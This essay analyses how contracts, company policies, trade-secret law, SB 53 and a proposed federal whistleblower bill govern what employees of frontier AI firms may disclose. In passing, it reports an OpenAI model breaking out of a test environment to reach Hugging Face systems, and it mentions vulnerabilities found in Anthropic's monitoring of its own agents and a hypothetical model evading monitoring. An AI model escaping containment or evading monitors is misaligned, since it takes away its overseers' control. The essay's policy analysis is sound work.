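# Employment contracts, company governance and the legal right to disclose in frontier AI firms

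## The contracts, company rules and laws that govern what an AI employee may say

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees see things that outsiders do not, such as test results for unreleased models, security failures and disputes over whether a model is safe to release. What employees may disclose depends partly on rules the company sets through the contract each of them signs and the policies it issues afterwards. Rules that parties make for themselves by contract, company policy or corporate charter are called private ordering. The state adds its own rules by forbidding some contract terms, protecting employees from punishment for some reports and requiring the company itself to report certain events.

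Most of what the public learns about AI developers' practices comes from the developers, either voluntarily or because they are required to disclose it (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Employees speak up only in exceptional cases. Their freedom to do so became a public issue in 2024, when current and former staff of frontier companies signed an open letter claiming "a right to warn" about advanced AI. Many of these companies are based in California, so California and federal law matter most to their staff.

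### The terms an employee signs

The basic document is the confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the employee promises not to reveal the company's non-public information. New staff usually sign it when they join, and the promise usually outlasts the job. A fairly ordinary example is Mary Cafasso's agreement with the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, which became the subject of a court dispute. Its text appears in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Cafasso could disclose confidential information only as far as her work required, could not take it off the premises without a corporate officer's written consent, and had to return it all when she left. According to National Law Review (2011), the agreement also had a stipulated-damages clause, which sets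 the damages for a breach in advance so that the company doesn't have to prove its losses.

Companies have a legitimate reason to demand these promises. Information counts as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has economic value for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A signed promise from every employee is the obvious precaution, and an AI company that did not require one would put its main asset at risk. The law professor Sonia Katyal explains in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that trade secrecy has become the default way to protect algorithms and source code, partly because patents and copyright protect them badly.

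"Non-public information" covers far more than trade secrets. It includes a failed safety test or an argument between two managers about a release date. In 2020 a California appeals court let three current and former Google employees proceed with a claim that the company's confidentiality agreement was unlawfully broad. JD Supra reported that the court split two to one and decided only that the claim could proceed. *Overly Broad Employee Confidentiality Provisions Violated California Law* (Deschenaux, 2020) describes a case that went further, in which the confidentiality terms were so broad that they worked as a ban on joining a competitor, which California law does not allow.

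A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that is true and reveals no secret. A former researcher who writes that her old employer is careless about safety, without revealing inside facts, breaks this clause even though she has kept her confidentiality agreement. Companies often ask for this promise in a separation agreement at the end of a job, when the employee wants something in return.

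Much of the money at stake for an AI company employee is equity. Employees earn shares or share-like units over several years, and the portion they have already earned is their vested equity. While the company remains private, they cannot sell it on an exchange and depend on the company to arrange or permit a sale. The equity documents may also let the company buy the units back or cancel them. Such terms can frighten an employee who would not be afraid of a lawsuit. OpenAI's exit agreement, which became public in 2024, tied vested equity to a promise not to disparage the company.

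An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. California courts generally let people sign away their rights to a jury and a public courtroom, as the case law in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) shows. An arbitration clause does not necessarily forbid anyone to speak, but arbitration hearings are usually closed, and documents that would have entered the public record in a lawsuit may stay private.

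The company also issues information-handling policies, which it can usually revise without having employees sign again. These policies determine which documents an employee may open, whether she may forward a file to a private account, and who must approve a research paper or a conversation with a journalist. An employee can be disciplined for breaking them even if no secret gets out.

Companies can enforce these policies because they can dismiss employees at will. In nearly every American state, either side may end the employment at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. A company that sues over a leak has to prove its case to a judge or an arbitrator, but it can dismiss the suspected leaker without proving anything unless she brings a claim. The law does limit the reasons for dismissal. In *D'Sa v. Playhut*, which Sheppard Mullin's *Another Setback for Non-Competition Clauses*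 summarises, an employee refused to sign a confidentiality agreement because it contained an unlawful one-year ban on working for competitors. The employee had to go to court to establish that the dismissal was unlawful, and the California Court of Appeal concluded that firing someone for refusing to sign such a ban violates public policy.

### Who writes and enforces them

In an American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which has final legal authority over the business. The board appoints the chief executive, the general counsel and a few other officers, who run the company from day to day. The legal and personnel departments, which report to these officers, normally write the employment forms and policies. The officers decide whether to sue a former employee, dismiss a current one or overlook a breach. The board can overrule these decisions, but only if it knows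 about them.

Some AI companies have another body above the board. A nonprofit foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Such a body can replace directors who displease it, but it does not usually deal with individual employees. Several frontier developers are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

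Cafasso needed an officer's written consent to remove files. Under the same wording, an employee who thinks the officers have made a dangerous decision would have to ask one of them for permission to take the evidence. Telling the board is different because the directors act for the company, and a confidentiality agreement is meant to keep information from people outside it. The company's own rules determine whether the employee has a practical way to reach the directors.

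### The firm's duty and the employee's right

Some laws require AI companies to disclose safety information, and others can protect employees who disclose it. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm, for people who report wrongdoing in an organisation. Whether a report qualifies as a protected disclosure depends on its subject, what the employee believed and who received it.

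For employees, reporting is nearly always a right rather than a duty. Bommasani and colleagues note that reporting systems typically require businesses to report and only permit everyone else to. An engineer who keeps quiet about an unreported incident has ordinarily broken no reporting law, though her employer has.

Suppose a company loses control of a model and someone is hurt. Its officers persuade themselves that the event falls outside the statutory definition, so they do not report it. If they are wrong, the company has breached its duty to the state, and its contracts with employees cannot change that because the state is not a party to them. But the regulator does not know there is anything to investigate. The employees who could tell it have promised to keep the company's information confidential, depend on the company for their salaries, and may hold equity that only the company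 can turn into cash. Much of the argument about AI employees' speech is about how these contracts can keep a breach hidden even though they cannot remove the duty to report.

New legal duties on firms also widen what employees can safely say, even where the legislature leaves the employment rules unchanged. Many existing protections cover only reports of a violation of law, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company might release a model in defiance of its own safety policy without breaking any law. An employee who reported that release could be unprotected. Once a statute requires the company to follow its published framework, the same release becomes unlawful, and a report about it is much more likely to count as a protected disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left aside how such protections fit with non-disclosure agreements, although they called the question essential.

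### Rules that a contract can change, and rules that it cannot

A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Dismissal at will is a default rule, because a company can make a binding promise to dismiss an employee only for good cause. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties have signed. A non-waiver rule is a mandatory rule that specifically prevents people from signing away a protection.

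The clearest American example is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Under Rule 21F-17, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information connected with the legal representation of a client. An AI engineer can therefore report suspected securities fraud to the SEC, however strict their confidentiality agreement is.

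She could not rely on the rule for much else, because it covers only one subject and one audience. A model that behaves dangerously is not in itself a securities violation, although misleading investors about the danger might be, and the rule does not cover conversations with a newspaper. Mandatory rules on disclosure tend to override the contract only for the disclosures they cover, and otherwise the contract applies as written.

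Employers also usually face no penalty for writing an unlawful term into a contract. Courts won't enforce the term, but using it is penalized only if a particular statute or regulation says so, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*. Rule 21F-17 is one such regulation. In 2023 the SEC entered into consent decrees with five companies over employment agreements or practices that it thought might deter reports, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies*. Most clauses in most employment contracts don't get this kind of scrutiny from a regulator.

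### When courts refuse to enforce a promise

Where no statute settles the matter, an employee can rely on an old doctrine of the common law, the law judges develop case by case. Courts will not enforce a contract term that is contrary to public policy. The standard statement is section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law that is not a statute. A term fails if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against enforcing it "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it, so a court will enforce the term if the two are about equal. RVCC's *Legality*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the section's wording.

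LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists the factors a court weighs in deciding whether to enforce a contract term. In favour of enforcement, the court considers what the parties expected, what someone would forfeit if the term failed, and any public interest in upholding it. Against enforcement, it considers how strong the opposing policy is, whether refusing to enforce the term would advance that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct connects to the term.

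The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1992) quoted a treatise that calls the meaning of public policy "vague and variable", but adopted the balancing test anyway. Judges' discretion is still limited. In a Massachusetts case involving the Beacon Hill Civic Association, which vLex reproduces, the court described public policy as a judicial conviction "grounded in legislation and precedent". The doctrine is therefore strongest where a legislature has already shown that it wants the information. An employee who tells a regulator about an incident that the company had to report can cite a statute, but one who tells the public about a dangerous but lawful model has much less to cite. I would not expect a court to find the balance "clearly" in her favour.

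In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), according to the legal research service Trellis, a California court held unenforceable a confidentiality agreement that barred a securities broker's customer from disclosing the underlying facts to anyone, including law enforcement and regulatory agencies. The doctrine was easy to apply because the agreement expressly barred disclosure to regulators, which connected the term directly to the harm.

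In *Cafasso*, an employee suspected her employer, General Dynamics, of defrauding the federal government. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue over such fraud on the government's behalf, in a *qui tam* action. After learning that her job would end, but before she left, Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of company data, tens of thousands of pages. She chose files by browsing folders and reading file names, without opening any documents. When something looked relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder." The files included communications with lawyers, trade secrets belonging to General Dynamics and other contractors, and at least one patent application under a government secrecy order. The company counterclaimed for breach of the confidentiality agreement.

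She admitted the breach and asked for a public-policy exception that would let people in her position disclose confidential information in support of a fraud claim. Taxpayers Against Fraud, an advocacy group, argued in a supporting brief that enforcing a private agreement against someone who had reported fraud to the government was inconsistent with recognised public policy. The trial judge had already rejected such an exception outright. National Law Review reports that he did not think the incentives in the False Claims Act created a policy in favour of breaking confidentiality agreements.

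The appeals court was more careful, seeing "some merit" in an exception but leaving the question open because no sensible exception could have covered what Cafasso did. The judges wrote that anyone relying on an exception would have to justify why taking the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim, which she had not done. They also upheld an award of attorneys' fees against her on the contract claim, while acknowledging that such awards can deter others from exposing fraud. Her fraud claim failed because her complaint did not adequately allege a false claim. Her retaliation claim failed because the executive who eliminated her post testified that he had not known about her inquiries, and she had no evidence to the contrary.

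Cafasso lost because she took far more than she could justify, so the usual summary, that whistleblowers must obey their confidentiality agreements, overstates the decision. People who took less have done better. In a case against the medical-device company Masimo, the people who reported the company had taken only documents relevant to the alleged fraud, and this was held not to be wrongful despite their non-disclosure agreements (Federal Bar Association, 2016). By comparison with these cases, an AI researcher who copies one incident memo for a regulator is in a stronger position than one who downloads a team's whole document store. But the researcher has to decide what to copy before any court has ruled on how much is too much, and *Cafasso* shows that someone who takes too much can be made to pay the company's legal fees.

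### Three views

People who agree on all of this law still disagree about what to do with it. Some would rely on confidentiality and internal channels, so that concerns reach those who can act on them and secrets stay inside the company. Others want a legal right to warn, which no contract could remove. Others would rely on boards and company structure, and make the company's leaders answerable for more than profit. They disagree about whether a clause that no court would enforce still keeps employees silent, how much existing statutes leave to the contract, and whether anyone can tell a dismissal for breach of policy from retaliation. They also disagree about whether an employee should go to the firm before the regulator or the public, and who inside the company should decide what regulators hear.

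## The case for confidentiality and internal reporting

One practical reason for companies to keep safety concerns internal is that a document that proves negligence may also help a thief or an attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, gives the fullest list of what a company wants to withhold. Under the RSP, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and may redact passages for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

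### What the companies want to protect

An AI company's most important intellectual property is its models' weights, the numbers they acquired in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it, and can try to strip out its safeguards. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn that theft of the weights threatens national competitiveness and security, and that losing tacit knowledge of how a company develops its models could do the same. A company can protect the weights with technical controls, but it has little except an engineer's promise to protect the know-how in her head. OpenAI also appeals to national security. In the post introducing its latest Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements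 bar current and former employees from doing unless the law protects the disclosure.

Some facts that look harmless are also valuable to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how a company divides its computing power between internal and public models. That split could reveal the company's research strategy, and other details about its internal models could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. A visible shift towards internal use might also push competitors to automate their own AI research faster. That last concern is a safety argument for secrecy, independent of the company's interest in profit.

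Hazardous detail is harder to handle because it is often what a worried employee would want to reveal. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Until the company fixes such vulnerabilities, a full list of them is both evidence of poor security and a guide to exploiting it.

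Disclosure can also violate users' privacy. An employee who wants to show that a model gave dangerous advice may need to publish a user's conversation without the user's consent. Anthropic promises to treat customers' content as confidential, and it may owe similar duties to business partners.

The companies' remaining argument is that confidentiality protects candour. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best discussed in ordinary research and product meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. People in those meetings need to be able to raise a tentative doubt and later withdraw it. If they expect their doubts to appear in the press, some will stop writing things down, and managers will invite fewer people to meetings. Homewood and colleagues list employee self-censorship as an obstacle even to confidential external reviews.

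Until July 2026, Anthropic's RSP required the company to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now requires the company to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. It counts on the employees who see the full text to object if the public version hides too much. On this argument, confidentiality lets a company show its problems to enough people for somebody to object.

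### Where trade-secret law draws the line

Trade-secret law gives companies remedies that do not depend on the employment contract. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue a person who discloses it in breach of a duty to keep it secret. A court can order the person to stop and award damages. If the breach was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top and make the person pay the owner's legal fees. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

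Trade secret remedies can also apply to safety information. The results of a failed experiment can be a trade secret, since a rival who learns what does not work saves the cost of running the same experiment. No remedy can restore secrecy once the information is generally known, so companies put a lot of effort into preventing disclosure.

An employee also owes her employer a duty of loyalty, even if she has signed nothing. She may not use its confidential information for her own benefit or pass it to others, and this part of the duty continues after she leaves. But the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, which deals with people who act for others, allows an agent to reveal that her principal is committing or about to commit a crime.

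The 2016 Act contains a more precise exception, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It gives a person immunity from civil and criminal liability under every federal and state trade-secret law if her disclosure meets three conditions:

- She makes it in confidence.
- She makes it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
- Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

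An employee may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she keeps it out of the public record. Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that explains it, in any contract that governs confidential information. An employer that does neither cannot recover the additional damages or its legal fees from that employee.

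Defenders of the present arrangement think Congress set the right limits on immunity. An employee who suspects a violation can speak to an official without first proving it, asking permission or removing the secrets. The official can then investigate without the secrets reaching competitors. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public because these would also make the information available to the company's rivals and foreign intelligence services.

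The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not help someone who reports a dangerous but lawful model. It covers liability under trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract, the claim General Dynamics won against Mary Cafasso. An employee facing a contract claim today could cite the Act as evidence of public policy, but would still have to persuade a judge. The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

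The immunity may also not get a lawsuit dismissed early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim, because the employee had to establish the immunity as a defence and the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he intended to use them. An engineer who is confident she meets all three conditions may still have to pay a lawyer to show it.

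### The channels inside the firms

Defenders of confidentiality also need to give employees a way to raise concerns when no law has been broken. OpenAI (2026) addresses this in the Raising Concerns Policy it issued in January. The policy distinguishes misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, from an "AI Safety Concern", which is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm.

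At OpenAI, a misconduct report leads to an investigation. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, check the proposed investigators for conflicts of interest and, barring special circumstances, give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team and subject experts instead review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. They may conclude that those people are already handling the concern, or refer it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. An engineer who thinks the right people had all the facts and still decided recklessly could go through the whole process without anyone ruling on her objection.

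OpenAI tells staff that they may always report to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and it promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports. These include reports to the California Attorney General about potentially catastrophic safety issues. The same policy classifies media leaks as misconduct and treats removing documents from the company's IT system as theft unless the law protects the removal. The policy therefore distinguishes disclosure to officials from disclosure to the press, much as the 2016 Act does.

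Anthropic built its formal channel around its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Staff can report a possible breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to update the board every quarter and to notify the board promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It also runs an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

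Anthropic published a separate policy on reporting RSP breaches in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, welcomed the publication but noted that this was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it does not cover every violation of law or misconduct unrelated to the RSP (AIWI, 2025). According to its public change log, Anthropic has since expanded the reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

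Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose that they have whistleblowing policies but do not publish them in full. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). That is a weak reason, since OpenAI has published its policy, which also applies only to people who work for OpenAI.

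| | OpenAI | Anthropic (RSP channel) | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Anthropic staff | xAI employees at xAI; no full public text at the other two |
| To whom | Managers, Compliance, Legal, HR or an anonymous line; outside authorities | Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a board member | No full public text |
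| About what | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Possible breaches of the RSP | No full public text |
| Promise against retaliation | Yes, for good-faith reports inside or to authorities | Yes, for people who report breaches | No full public text |
| Can the company change it alone? | Yes | Yes, with board approval after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, and outsiders might not notice |

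### What outside assessments have found

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and asked legal and governance specialists to review the analysis. It gave OpenAI 13 recommendations and called five of them critical. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy at least partly addressed eight of the 13, including three of the five critical ones. It credited OpenAI for giving Compliance a larger role, creating a separate category for safety concerns and adding deadlines. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received the recommendations, so AIWI's influence is uncertain.

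The remaining gaps matter most to someone with a complaint about senior people. AIWI found no appeal for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee and no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. It also found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for people who use the internal channel. However, OpenAI opened its anonymous channel to all personnel, while SB 53 requires one only for covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. AIWI's assessment was a preliminary review of a document, and AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do more in practice than it had written down.

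A second AIWI assessment, *AI Companies*, rates six firms only on how much they publish about whistleblowing. It has three levels: disclosing that a policy exists, publishing the policy and system, and publishing results such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints. All six firms, including the French company Mistral, reach the lowest level, but only OpenAI reaches the second and none reaches the third. A company could therefore score higher by publishing a bad policy than by keeping a good one private. Publishing results is fairly common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

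The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), published shortly before Anthropic released its RSP reporting policy, recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy. However, Anthropic had described in its questionnaire answers who was covered, how it protected confidentiality and what protection it gave to external reports. Companies wrote these answers about themselves, so the answers are better evidence of what a policy contains than of how managers apply it.

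Evidence from employees is thinner. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no sample size or percentages for these findings, so they show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not how many.

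Research on other industries gives the companies some support. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is an association, and well-run firms may attract more reports, but it fits the claim that internal channels catch problems early.

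AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people, however, start by reporting internally. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of those who received awards from its whistleblower programme had first raised the matter within their organisation. If nearly everyone reports internally, internal reporters will make up most retaliation cases even when each of them faces no higher risk, so the 90% figure is a weaker reason to go outside first than it first appears. Still, these cases show that using the official channel does not guarantee safety.

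### Which interests justify which clause

Confidentiality terms are easy to justify for weights, training methods, unpatched vulnerabilities and users' private data. Disclosing any of these can do irreversible harm, and an employee can usually describe a safety failure without revealing them. For example, a rival would learn very little from the statement "We released the model before finishing the tests."

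The usual confidentiality agreement covers that sentence as well, but companies don't need an agreement that broad to protect their interests. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can handle most of the risks of disclosure by publishing high-level summaries, delaying some details and sending the sensitive remainder to regulators or trusted outsiders. They found one risk, embarrassment, that these methods could not fully remove. A company that lets its models work with little human oversight may attract criticism if people find out. It would understandably prefer to keep this private, but that preference is not covered by any of the reasons for redaction that Anthropic lists.

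A better argument for broad confidentiality clauses is that an employee cannot always tell which details would help a competitor or an attacker, and a company cannot list every future secret in a contract. Accusations without evidence are also easy to deny, so people who go public are tempted to attach documents, which contain more information than is needed to prove the point. These are good reasons to require employees to take care over what they disclose and to whom, but they don't justify treating a general statement about a skipped test the same way as a leak of source code.

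The candour argument supports keeping internal discussions confidential for a while, especially who said what. It is weaker once a decision has been made and someone wants to describe its consequences. Secrecy can also keep executives from hearing bad news. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell an outside reviewer about compliance problems they haven't shared with upper management.

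None of the companies' stated interests justifies a non-disparagement clause as a standard term of employment. The confidentiality agreement already covers remarks that reveal secrets, and the company can sue for defamation over false remarks that damage it, so the clause adds only a ban on honest criticism. The clause is easiest to justify when two parties settle a dispute and each agrees to stop attacking the other, but that is a different bargain from one that every departing employee must accept.

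The leading companies have largely conceded this. AIWI recounts that after the controversy of May 2024, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future employment contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard agreements. In the RSP, it now promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage current or former employees or candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anthropic may still use such a clause for other subjects, but the clause must allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that it exists.

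Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports show that a company can protect secrets without restricting criticism. The reviewers must keep information such as model architecture and costs confidential. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

### Promises that the company can withdraw

The objection to relying on these promises is that the companies can rewrite them. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim it, and most American contracts preserve dismissal at will. California law also gives employers considerable freedom to change their policies. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's supreme court allowed an employer to end a job-security policy of indefinite duration, provided it had kept the policy for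 a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and did not interfere with vested benefits.

Such documents can change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of the RSP into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the first of them dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an initially negative reaction, because the change seemed to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It reports a more favourable view after a closer reading, mainly because the new version introduced Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Both still depend heavily on what the company reports about itself. Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement is in the same document and can be revised in the same way.

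Anthropic replies that a policy for a fast-changing technology must change as the company learns, and that it has made silent changes difficult. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees with power over board appointments. The company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. Many revisions have also strengthened the protections. OpenAI's policy grew from three pages to thirteen, and Anthropic gave its staff more ways to report a breach. Publication also adds some competitive pressure. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision could push other companies to follow.

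This is a good reply where the promise concerns technical thresholds, which a company may discover it has set in the wrong place. It is much less convincing for a promise not to punish people who report in good faith, because no discovery about AI is likely to make punishing them necessary. The companies could give up their power to withdraw that promise by putting it in each employment contract, which they could then change only with the employee's agreement. OpenAI has already done something comparable by releasing former staff from their non-disparagement promises. In California a written release ends an obligation even if the person released gives nothing in return, so a later change of policy could not revive those promises.

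## The case for a legal right to warn that no contract can remove

OpenAI's former staff got their release because the company chose to grant it after a public scandal. Reformers want employees to have protection that does not depend on a company's choice. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. Eleven came from OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

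The signatories noted that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change that. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might be at fault.

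They thought ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since created legal duties in California that cover some of those risks. The argument now applies to fewer cases, but a developer can still release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

The letter asked companies for four commitments:

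1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
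4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories made a modest request that companies allow public criticism that reveals no secrets, and a much bigger one, with conditions, that they allow employees to publish confidential information. Even a company that agreed to all four requests could later change its mind, so reformers turned to legislation.

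### What the federal bill would do

The leading federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on 15 May 2025. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against people for making certain reports about AI.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. A contractor who tests a model for three months would have the same protection as a permanent researcher. The bill sets no minimum employer size, so it would also apply to a hospital or a bank that uses AI. Someone at an outside evaluation organisation would have less protection. She could bring a claim against her own employer, but apparently not against an AI company that excluded her, unless that company also paid her.

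Under the bill, the report must concern an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of that definition responds to the 2024 letter, because it applies even when no one has broken a law.

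Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call this the bill's defining feature in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Their example is the incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Federal law has long protected government employees who report a substantial and specific danger, and courts have not required that danger to be catastrophic. SB 53, by contrast, generally requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

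The bill is slightly narrower than this praise suggests, because the employee has to report a failure to respond properly to the danger as well as the danger itself. An employee who takes a bad test result to a regulator before her managers have had a chance to react would have a weaker claim to protection than one whose managers have read the result and carried on.

The word "specific" may also be hard to apply to AI risks. Suppose an engineer thinks her company's monitoring would miss a model that was trying to escape. The danger is substantial, but she cannot say which model will try to escape or when. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a looser test for a hypothetical government-run project to build human-level AI. It would protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover the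 engineer, but it might also cover someone who objects to building advanced AI at all and has noticed nothing unusual at their company, so legislators have some reason to keep the stricter wording.

The bill would protect employees even if their warnings turned out to be wrong. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that employees would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill's standard, "reasonably believes", is slightly stricter than good faith, since a sincere belief can be unreasonable.

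The Act protects reports to the Attorney General, to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and to any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to a colleague who has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or an independent expert organisation of the kind the letter's signatories wanted.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures and burdens of proof taken from an aviation safety law. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The listed remedies do not mention equity, so she would have to recover any lost shares as compensatory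 damages or as another "appropriate remedy".

The bill's non-waiver rule would give reformers a guarantee that a company policy cannot. No contract, policy or condition of employment could remove or alter these rights and remedies, and the rule expressly covers agreements to arbitrate or mediate before seeking relief. An employee who had signed an arbitration clause could therefore take her retaliation claim to the Labor Department and then to open court, where the evidence would normally become public. Her other disputes with the company, such as one over a bonus, could still go to a private arbitrator.

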